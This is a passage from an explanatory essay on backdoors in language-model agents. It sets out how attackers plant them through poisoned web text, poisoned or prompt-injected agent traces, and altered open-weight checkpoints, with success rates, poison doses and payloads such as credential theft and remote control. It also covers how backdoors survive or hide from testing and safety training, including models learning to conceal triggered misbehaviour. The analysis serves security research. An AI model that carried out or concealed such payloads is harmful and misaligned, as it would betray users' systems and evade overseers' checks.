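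All these figures leave out some of the most relevant use. Both studies of Claude Code sessions cover only interactive use, in which a person is present to type the requests. Many agents run from scripts or on a schedule with no one present, and Anthropic describes this non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Oversight of these agents is presumably weaker, though some organizations may review the results carefully.

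Nearly all the detailed data also come from one developer, which sells agents and argues against rules that would require approval of every action. Its figures cover only its own models, whose weights outsiders can't download or alter. The company in the example ran a stranger's version of an open-weight model on its own computers, so no developer would have records of how closely anyone watched it. Such users are among the most exposed to backdoored checkpoints, but how often they run models with limited oversight is largely a guess.

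## How a backdoor gets into a model

The company in the example downloaded a checkpoint that a stranger had altered. An attacker can also try to plant a backdoor with much less access, while a developer is still training the model. The evidence for premise 2, that realistic attackers can plant backdoors, differs by route:

| Route | What the attacker does | What the attacker doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
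| Public text | Publishes documents and waits for a developer to collect them for pretraining | The rest of the data, the filtering, all later training |
| Recorded agent behaviour | Supplies records of agents at work, or tampers with a website or tool that an agent uses while a developer records it | The original model, the other records, the training method |
| A republished checkpoint | Alters an open-weight model and publishes the result | Who downloads it, in which harness and with what permissions |

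Someone who has a checkpoint can also edit the weights directly, without any training examples. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security blog article, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) name poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to make coding agents run malicious code.

### Public text

Much pretraining text comes from public web pages, so an attacker can add to it by publishing something online. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text.

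In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives that number as 250. If each were 1,000 tokens long, those documents would make up about a millionth of the largest training set.

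However, the payload was gibberish, which is easier to produce than the working command an agent has to write in a form that its harness accepts. The backdoor also has to survive the post-training that turns the model into an agent.

Hu and colleagues tested whether public text could plant an action under those conditions. Their attacker could add documents to the pretraining data, but didn't know the model's design, the rest of the data or how the developer would post-train the model. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens. The attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens, or about half a million documents of roughly 200 tokens each. The researchers then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that writes commands. This training included examples of good responses, comparisons between better and worse ones, and practice on tasks that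 a program could score.

The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the command. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which came from the user's own request. The other was a string of rare characters in text attached to the request, such as a chat message.

Hu and colleagues also compared poisoned documents that imitated conversations, in which an assistant answers the trigger with the payload, with documents that stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose. Prose worked far better. With the file path and the largest model, the payload appeared at least once in 32 runs on 92.7% of prompts after training on prose, and on 3.2% after training on imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding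 in a certain way but leaves a belief about what a situation calls for intact. Prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like any other technical document.

These are the results for the prose documents after all post-training, averaged over three separately trained models of each size:

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 runs | File path, single run | Rare string, at least once in 32 runs | Rare string, single run |
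|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The attack was stronger in larger models for both triggers. It also varied a lot between models that differed only in the randomness of training. Among models with 1.7 billion weights, the 32-run figure for the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

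The poisoned models almost never produced the payload without the trigger. They never did on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they did in at most 0.06% of runs on the rare-string tasks. Their general ability was also intact. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a model without the poison.

### What 92.7% means

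The 92.7% figure does not mean that the payload appears in 92.7% of runs. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the payload appears in a single run on prompt $i$, and let there be $n$ prompts. The two rates are

$$\text{single run} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{at least once in 32} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{32}\right]$$

If every prompt had the same chance $p$, then $1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927$, so $p$ would be about 8%. The measured single-run rate was 50.9%, more than six times as high.

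The two figures differ because some prompts set off the payload much more reliably than others. If half of all prompts always worked and the other half never did, the single-run and 32-run rates would both be 50%. For a given 32-run rate, the single-run rate is lowest when every prompt is equally likely to set off the payload, so 8% is a minimum rather than an estimate. The same calculation for the rare string gives a minimum of about 0.35%, and the measured rate was 1.8%.

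The relevant rate depends on how often the agent meets the trigger. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-run figure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. That is reasonable for a file path that appears in a company's requests every day. If the attacker has to plant a rare string on a web page that the agent might visit once, the single-run rate is more relevant, and at 1.8% the attack would rarely succeed.

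### What the pretraining result leaves open

The triggers may not fully explain the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues tested the file path in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. Their controls also didn't include setup requests that mention a different company's path. The results therefore don't show how much of the effect came from the company's name and how much from the kind of request.

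The agents were also simple. In each test the agent gave one reply, and Hu and colleagues searched the text for the payload but didn't run the payload. A second language model judged that 98.5% of the payloads triggered by the file path would have worked. But the poisoned 4-billion-weight models matched the correct command exactly on only 11.5% of ordinary tasks, about the same as a clean model, so both were too inaccurate for real work.

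Smaller doses were much weaker. The researchers trained one 4-billion-weight model at each of several doses, using the rare string:

| Poisoned documents | Share of the data | At least once in 32 runs | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest dose did slightly better than one twenty times as large, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. In a separate run, 50,000 documents gave a 1.7-billion-weight model a 32-run rate of 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the larger model, but the documents made up a larger share of the smaller model's data. With only one model per dose, these results cannot show how the effect depends on the number of documents, their share of the data and the size of the model.

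In five tests across all three model sizes, 250 documents never produced the payload. Souly and colleagues found that number sufficient for gibberish, but it was not enough for this action, at least in models this small.

### Whether planted text reaches the training data

Hu and colleagues assumed that the poisoned documents would get into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often that would happen if an attacker used a program to post comments on websites. Posting on real sites could have harmed their users, so the researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages and put the copies through the filters from a public training project. They multiplied three shares:

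$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is in the extracted text}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of attempts would put a comment into the training data. To place 250 comments, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comments. A program could do this. By the same calculation, placing half a million comments would take about 380 million pages and some 13 million posts, and an operation that large would be much more likely to attract attention.

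This comparison is rough. The test comments averaged 37.5 words and shared their pages with other material, while Hu and colleagues added whole documents. An attacker could also publish on their own sites or choose pages more likely to pass the filters. But some pages that show comments block automated posting, and another developer's filters might be stricter. Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, but these were useless for this purpose because their text doesn't appear in the stored pages.

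Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed strange-looking poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language. This suggests that rewriting would not reliably remove prose like that in Hu and colleagues' study.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. At a dose of 0.1%, pretraining shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean post-training, 7.4 points of this shift remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend.

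The two results may be compatible, because a preference, unlike a backdoor, has no trigger and affects every question about the two companies. Ordinary post-training could weaken the preference by changing how the model answers questions in general, but it would rarely include the unusual situation that triggers a backdoor. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so it is unclear whether the increase with size that Hu and colleagues found holds for all poisoned pretraining.

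### Recorded agent behaviour

To make a model a better agent, developers often fine-tune it on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. They may get traces from outsiders, or record a stronger model, called the teacher, using websites and tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on both sources. They used a customer-service agent for an online shop and an agent that browses the web. The payload sent the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server.

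In the simpler attack, the attacker supplies some of the traces. For the shop agent, the researchers added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones and ran three trials:

| Poisoned traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.02% |
| 100 | 97.13% |

A jump from 1% to 97% with 20 more traces is very steep, and the exact threshold probably depends on the model and how it was trained. But the order of magnitude is worrying, because one contributor could easily write 100 traces. Backdooring the web agent took somewhat more poisoned records. The smallest number that had any effect was 225 out of about 45,000, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%.

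Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded in 47% of the shop tasks for a model with 3 billion weights and in 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The web tests also suggest that an attacker doesn't need a strange trigger. When 5% of the data was poisoned, a trigger in natural language worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time.

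The other attack doesn't require access to the dataset. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or in the output of a tool, and the teacher obeys them while the developer is recording. The resulting trace shows an agent doing something harmful as if it were part of the job. If the developer keeps that trace, the student model trained on it will learn to do the same.

In these tests, about 200 traces for the shop agent (5%) and 1,242 records for the web agent (2.3%) contained the harmful action. Language models had already checked the web agent's traces for quality without filtering out the harmful ones. The attack succeeded in 100% of trials with the shop agent and 91.65% with the web agent. The shop agent completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6% before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning would have looked successful to its developer.

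Boisvert and colleagues ask whether this is only prompt injection, since they set off the payload with the same hidden instructions that had worked on the teacher. Without the fine-tuning, the student followed those instructions 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web. Training on the poisoned traces clearly made it more likely to follow them. But the instructions still specify the harmful action, so the result is better described as a learned weakness to one particular injection. It is weaker evidence for a backdoor than the tests with supplied traces, where the trigger looks harmless.

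The researchers also controlled how often the teacher saw the hidden instructions. A real attacker would have to guess which sites or tools a developer will use, and get the teacher to visit them often enough. Tampering with one popular tool might be sufficient, but the researchers didn't estimate how likely that is.

The models also did not go through reinforcement learning afterwards, in which they would have practised tasks and been rewarded for success. Boisvert and colleagues argue that such training would be unlikely to remove the backdoor, because an agent that leaks data and still completes its task gets the full reward. The argument is sound if the reward depends only on the result, but a developer who scores each step could penalize the leak.

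### A republished checkpoint

An attacker who publishes an altered model controls far more of the process. In the study by Syros and colleagues, the attacker chooses the training data, method, trigger and payload. The attacker can also run popular harnesses beforehand to see what input they give the model, but cannot intervene once the model is published.

The researchers altered two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, which are small enough for people to run on their own computers. They tested three payloads. One deleted the project the agent was working on, one leaked every later command to the attacker, and one opened the computer to remote control. Fine-tuning planted the backdoor but made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers followed it with a short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The fine-tuning took a single data-centre graphics processor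 and the reinforcement learning took four, so a small group with some expertise could carry out the attack.

For the main tests, the researchers put the trigger into five real open-source projects and gave the agent harmless jobs, such as describing how a project's tests were organized. They ran each job 20 times. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of runs after fine-tuning, depending on the model and the payload. With half as many poisoned examples, it succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4% of runs. On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time even with fewer poisoned examples, so testing only on familiar tasks would have greatly overstated how well it works.

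The highest rate, 96.2%, was for the 4-billion-weight model with the command-leaking payload, after reinforcement learning. These rates exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger, which made up between 1% and 10% of runs at the larger dose. The payload almost never appeared without the trigger. The one exception in the main tests was the 9-billion-weight model with the remote-control payload, which appeared without it in 5% of runs, all in a single project.

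Whether the altered models kept their ordinary performance depends on the model. The scores below are averages on two sets of coding tasks, with runs that exceeded the time limit included:

| Model and test | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
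| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The smaller model was about as good as the original. The larger one was too, but only if the runs that timed out are excluded. Without them, it scored 57.8% against the original's 51.3% on the first test and 57.9% against 59.2% on the second. Users would care about the timeouts too, since a task that never finishes is a failure. But few people carefully compare a downloaded model with its original, and a small loss in performance wouldn't point to a backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data also lowers their scores by about five points.

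The comparison also slightly favors the attacker, because the original models didn't get the extra reinforcement learning. A clean version with the same extra training might have scored higher than the backdoored one. Still, someone browsing a public website would see only a small model with good scores.

The backdoor also worked in harnesses that the researchers hadn't used to produce the training examples, though less reliably. For the 4-billion-weight model, the success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, where the examples came from, 74.0% in a harness called Pi and 37.3% in Codex CLI. For the 9-billion-weight model, the rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. An attacker can instead limit the backdoor to one harness. When the researchers tied it to a tool that only Claude Code offers, it worked there in 62.8% of runs for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It never worked in Pi, so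 a buyer who tested such a model only in Pi would not find the backdoor.

Defenders may be able to spot the attack in the reasoning these models write out before they act. The successful versions explicitly mentioned the trigger there, though people who rarely check an agent's commands probably don't read its reasoning either. When the researchers left these mentions out of the training examples, the attack's success rate in the unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% and 0%. But Syros and colleagues cite work on other models whose written reasoning didn't reveal the attack, so defenders can't count on the reasoning to expose future attacks.

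### Why no real attack has come to light

All these attackers were researchers. No real attack of this kind is publicly known, and Reese and colleagues found no coordinated attack when they searched public repositories.

The lack of known victims is fairly good evidence against a large campaign. A backdoor that had gone off at hundreds of companies would have left evidence such as stolen files and odd log entries, and somebody would probably have noticed that the victims used the same model. The lack of known victims is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that hasn't gone off yet, because it would have no victims, or against an attack on one firm, because that firm might never examine the model.

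Attackers have also had little time to profit from such backdoors, because agents with broad permissions are recent. For these reasons, the absence of known cases offers little reassurance about the next few years, though it isn't evidence that hidden attacks exist.

A better explanation for the absence may be that attackers have easier options. The hidden instructions in Boisvert and colleagues' tests sometimes worked even on models that nobody had poisoned. An attacker who can already place instructions where an agent will read them may see no reason to take months to poison its training data. Someone who wants to harm people who download files from strangers can also publish ordinary malicious software, which requires no trigger or expertise in language models.

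Attackers have easier options, such as prompt injection, which is probably the best reason to think that backdoors will remain rare for now. But unlike those attacks, a backdoor can affect everyone who uses a model, for as long as they use it, and its trigger can be something the victim already has. If developers get better at stopping prompt injection, backdoors will become relatively more attractive. The attackers most likely to want them are patient and well funded, and would accept fewer and slower successes if they went unnoticed.

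### Small models and fixed payloads

Another objection is that the tests used models much smaller than the best ones. The largest model had 4 billion parameters in the pretraining study of actions, 9 billion in the study of coding agents, 13 billion in the gibberish study and 32 billion in the shop study.

The objection that the tests used small models is weak for republished checkpoints. People download small models because they can run them on their own machines, so the tests used the kind of model that a victim would choose. The objection matters more for the other two routes, where the evidence on size is mixed. The attack grew stronger with model size in the pretraining study, levelled off above 7 billion weights in the shop, and showed no consistent trend in the coding agents. There is little support for the claim that larger models are safer, or for any precise forecast of how much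 more vulnerable they would be.

The payloads were also simple, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fixed piece of text. They did not show that poisoned pretraining can plant a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a subtle flaw suited to each program an agent edits. For many attackers a fixed command would be enough, because a script on their own server can do the adapting. But the server's address is in the weights, so the attacker can't change it after the model is released. If someone shuts down that server or blocks the connection, the payload fails.

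An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can also train a model to adapt its payload to the situation. The shop agent filled in the details of whichever customer it was serving, and the models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote insecure code to fit the task. The limitation to fixed payloads therefore applies mainly to attacks through public text.

### What nobody has shown for frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, differ from the models in these tests in more than size. Their developers filter data more heavily, use much more post-training and publish few details of either. Many also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage would affect poisoning.

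For public text, the largest uncertainty is how much poisoned text an attacker needs. If it were 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set, the attacker would have to get about 50 million documents of 200 tokens into the data, which seems out of reach for nearly anyone. If half a million documents were enough regardless of the size of the training set, a government or a determined group might manage it. Results for backdoors that produce gibberish favour a constant number, but no study has shown that this holds for backdoors that trigger actions. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. Their trend gives this some support but covers only a sevenfold range of sizes.

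The numbers are more worrying for recorded behaviour. A hundred bad traces would be easy to produce, but outsiders don't know how many traces frontier developers collect from places an attacker can reach, or how carefully they check them. Reinforcement learning is also a large part of how these developers train agents, and Boisvert and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

Republished checkpoints threaten users of even the largest open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can alter and republish the weights. People who use a closed frontier model through its developer don't face this threat, since no stranger has handled the weights. Syros and colleagues didn't test the largest open-weight models, but nothing in their results suggests that the attack would fail on them, and the attacker would still choose all the training data.

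## Why testing and further training can leave a backdoor in place

Someone who downloads a stranger's checkpoint can test it before using it, train it further on clean data, or both. Premise 3 is that a backdoor can survive these precautions. The argument about testing is mostly arithmetic, while the argument about training relies on experiments whose results vary a good deal.

### How much a random test covers

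Suppose the trigger occurs in a share $q$ of ordinary prompts and a tester tries $m$ prompts drawn at random from the same mix. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and the tester tries 100,000, the chance of hitting it at least once is about 9.5%. The payload doesn't always follow the trigger. If it appears in 8% of triggered runs, each prompt has a $0.08q$ chance of revealing it, where $q$ is the trigger's frequency, and the tester's overall chance falls to about 0.8%. For a 95% chance that the payload appears at least once, the tester would need about 37 million prompts, and would then have to notice what might be a single bad action among them.

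A popular model's users will run far more prompts than any tester. If they ran ten million prompts a day, the same trigger would come up about ten times a day, and the payload would appear five or six times a week.

The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model will get in use. In the invented example, the folder name came up once in seven months, or about once in 7,000 tasks. If that was its true rate, a test on 1,000 of the company's own tasks would have had a 13% chance of including it, while a test on 1,000 public coding problems would have had almost no chance. Testing a model on the company's own tasks is therefore better than relying on published scores, but it is still a weak check.

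If the trigger is a future date, $q$ is zero today, and no number of tests will trigger the backdoor unless the testers change the date. Testers can easily vary dates and input lengths, but they can't try every possible phrase or folder name. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn that testers may be unable to detect a backdoor if its trigger never occurs in their tests.

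### *Sleeper Agents* and safety training

A developer could instead try to train the behaviour away without finding the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024 by planting two backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. The other made a model repeat a hostile sentence whenever a marker of deployment came before the request.

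They then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers of that kind.
- Adversarial training, which searches automatically for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehaviour.

According to Matsuoka, none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Code the models wrote with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but when the trigger was absent, the models resembled clean ones.

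In some settings, adversarial training also made the model better at recognizing its exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that nearly matched. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such models as more effective at hiding the unsafe behaviour. A simple mechanism could produce this effect without a deliberate strategy by the model. A new backdoor may respond to inputs that only resemble its trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will mostly find these near matches, and penalizing the misbehaviour they cause teaches the model to respond to the exact trigger alone. The developer then sees fewer failures in each round of testing, although the backdoor still works.

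The evidence that larger models are more resistant to backdoor removal is limited. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports this result, but *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, notes that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning.

### Why clean training affects a backdoor only indirectly

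Clean examples show a model what to do when the trigger is absent. They contain no example of the right response when it is present, so any effect on the backdoor is a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this with two measures of error. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ is the model's error on the clean examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is its error at producing the payload when the trigger is present, so a strong backdoor has a low $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$. Each error has a gradient, $G_{\text{cl}}$ or $G_{\text{bd}}$, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest. A step of clean training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against $G_{\text{cl}}$, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. To a first approximation,

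$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

The product $G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If it is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor by raising its error. If it is zero, the backdoor is unchanged, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens it. Examples that paired the trigger with a normal response would directly train the model not to produce the payload. Without them, the backdoor weakens only to the extent that the clean task happens to conflict with it. This weakening also slows once the model has learned the clean examples, because $G_{\text{cl}}$ is then close to zero whether or not the backdoor is gone.

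Clean training can still have a large side effect on a backdoor. In all three models that Zhan and colleagues measured, the product was negative for an ordinary backdoor, so clean training should at least begin to weaken it. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the researchers also ran the full training.

### Coding agents after clean training

In the attack that Zhan and colleagues studied, the attacker publishes a model with a backdoor that uploads a user's credentials, and can place the trigger in material that a coding agent may read. An unsuspecting developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean records of successful coding work, then applies reinforcement learning that rewards it for fixing software bugs. The researchers ran each model once in each of 100 situations containing the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the model wrote the upload command.

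The researchers also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had trained further before release so that it would better withstand later training on clean data. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer's agent would do and which harness it would use, but had none of the developer's data.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor at release | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
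|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost nothing more. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so when the measured rate is 8%, the true rate could be about 4% to 15%, and the changes of one or two points are probably noise. More fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model but didn't eliminate it.

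Reinforcement learning failed to remove the backdoor because the model practised on clean tasks. It presumably never met the trigger or produced the payload, so the reward had nothing to penalize. Zhan and colleagues, citing a version of *Malice in Agentland* revised in August 2026, report that Boisvert and colleagues saw the same in shop and web agents, which got better at their tasks while the attack success rate stayed essentially unchanged. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data also survived reinforcement learning, weakening modestly at most.

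Cutting the attack success rate from 100% to 8% is a large improvement, but an agent that encounters the trigger often will probably still produce the payload eventually. The partial cleaning also makes the backdoor harder to find. In the calculation above, a tester with 100,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of seeing the payload if it always follows the trigger, but only a 0.8% chance if clean training has cut the rate to 8%.

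Even a tester who knew the trigger could underestimate a backdoor by using short tests that present the trigger immediately. The table gives results for triggers placed at random points in the agent's work, where the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model succeeded in 20% of tests. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the first possible point instead, the backdoor succeeded in 2% of tests.

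The agents in this study were poor programmers, which limits how far the results apply to products that people would buy. After all the training, the 7-billion-weight model solved 9% of a standard set of 300 coding problems. Planting the backdoor cut the 30-billion-weight model's score from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a developer who compared the backdoored model with the original would probably have rejected it for that reason alone.

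### Complex and simple backdoors in *AutoBackdoor*

Clean training sometimes does much better. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, had a language-model agent write poisoned training examples whose triggers were natural phrases. They conclude that existing defences often fail against the resulting backdoors, but an appendix reports that clean training completely removed one of them, in a model that reviews scientific papers:

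| Backdoor | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one restaurant chain | 96% | 73% |
| Makes a false claim about a company | 98% | 69% |
| Writes a favourable review of any scientific paper | 8% to 56%, depending on the dose of poison | 0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that a model loses its backdoor when it has to relearn a sophisticated skill such as peer review. That may be right, but their comparison can't show it, because the two clean-ups differed in almost everything else. For the first two backdoors, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights for two passes over 200 general instructions. For the third, they trained a model with 14 billion weights for three passes over new paper reviews. The review backdoor was also much weaker to begin with. The equation above suggests another explanation, which is that new reviews conflict directly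 with a habit of writing dishonest ones, while a few hundred general instructions have little to do with recommending restaurants.

The 73% figure also overstates how much of the restaurant backdoor remained. An unaltered model already named that chain in 33% of answers to such requests, so the backdoor had added about 63 percentage points, and clean training removed 23 of them. In the review test, zero successes on 100 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. All three payloads were text, so these results don't show how an agent's actions would respond.

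*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed during the original training with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples teach the model to associate the unusual response with the trigger rather than with the task in general. A developer who dilutes an untrusted dataset with clean data may therefore make a backdoor more precise. This result is not evidence against training on clean data afterwards.

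### A replication with mixed results

The replication of *Sleeper Agents* used open models with 8 and 70 billion weights and the backdoor that makes a model repeat a hostile sentence. The backdoor worked every time before the replicators tried to remove it. One remedy was ordinary training on helpful answers. The other was training on the same requests with answers in the style of a pirate, which gave the model something new to learn. The replicators counted a remedy as a failure if it worked only by badly damaging the model's general ability.

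The replicators also varied how they planted the backdoor. In some versions, a model wrote out its reasoning before giving the normal answers used in the training data, and the replicators then deleted that reasoning. They tried two optimizers, which are the rules that convert errors into changes to the weights.

| Model size | Reasoning first | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
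|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Standard | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Standard | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | Alternative | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Standard | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Standard | Survived | Survived |

Two of these comparisons conflict with the original study. Hubinger and colleagues found that the version with reasoning lasted longer, but in the replication it was easier to remove. The most durable backdoor was also in a small model, though the replicators call their evidence on size weak and note that other small-model replications suggest the opposite.

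The replicators suspect that training the models to talk like pirates worked because the new style spread to every kind of input, including inputs with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when they trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. In several runs of ordinary training, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, which the replicators couldn't predict or prevent. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor had faded would have wrongly concluded that it was gone, even with a perfect test.

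Results also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Tripling it made pirate training remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models more than ten times faster, but also lowered the models' scores on general tests. The replicators describe this loss as moderate and expect that further training could recover most of it.

### Methods that remove more

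Other methods give the model examples of how to behave when a trigger is present. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained poisoned models to name their own triggers. The model proposed a trigger, a program added it to ten requests, and the model earned a higher reward the more often the responses showed the suspected bad behaviour. The researchers then retrained the model to respond safely to requests containing its best proposals.

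Across five backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 54–100% to 0–5%. For one of them, a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, it fell from 54% to zero. When the models were instead retrained on triggers guessed by a standard search, the attacks still succeeded 36% to 100% of the time. This helps explain why adversarial training failed earlier, although it can work well if it finds the real trigger.

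The method requires information that many defenders lack. A defender must know what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it, and must have the poisoned training data. The method begins by training the model on those examples in reverse, from response to request, and it failed when Shen and colleagues skipped that step. A company could therefore use the method on a model it had fine-tuned on contaminated data, but not on a finished checkpoint it had downloaded.

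Huang and colleagues tested a remedy for that second company. The defender plants another backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this will remove the unknown backdoor too. They ran 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights that used tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks.

Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. The others remained in full or in part, or their triggers now set off the second backdoor's payload. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining ones. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that the researchers scored in detail. When a model contained several unknown backdoors, the procedure removed 19 of 21.

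These are the most encouraging results for anyone who has only a checkpoint, but they come from one base model and from backdoors that nobody had designed to resist removal. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a cleaned model that behaved normally. The backdoor may therefore have been dormant, as it was after the pirate training.

### Backdoors that researchers built to last

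Researchers designed the most durable of these backdoors to last, so the results show that such backdoors are possible, but they may not be typical. Some evidence supports this caution. The replicators took sleeper agents made by three other people or groups and trained them further on ordinary helpful answers, which removed the backdoors with little damage to the models. They conclude that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), backdoors with ordinary triggers took hold reliably only in the smallest model, which had half a billion weights.

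But an attacker who controls a checkpoint and wants a backdoor to last can put copies through clean training and publish whichever version holds up best, so the average research backdoor is a poor guide to what a competent attacker would release. In the 7-billion-weight coding agent, the prepared backdoor survived at 76%, compared with 20% for the ordinary one. The attacker still has to guess what kind of training will follow, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or different training would have removed their prepared version.

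How much the objection weakens premise 3 depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. An attacker who republishes a finished agent may not need the backdoor to survive further training, because many users, like the company in the example, run a model exactly as they downloaded it. The objection is stronger when the attacker poisons public text, because the backdoor then has to survive private training that the attacker can't test it against. Even so, the objection doesn't explain the pretraining backdoors that survived clean post-training. It is strongest against using *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about goals that a model develops by accident, since nobody would have engineered those to survive. Matsuoka notes that the study doesn't show models becoming deceptive on their own.

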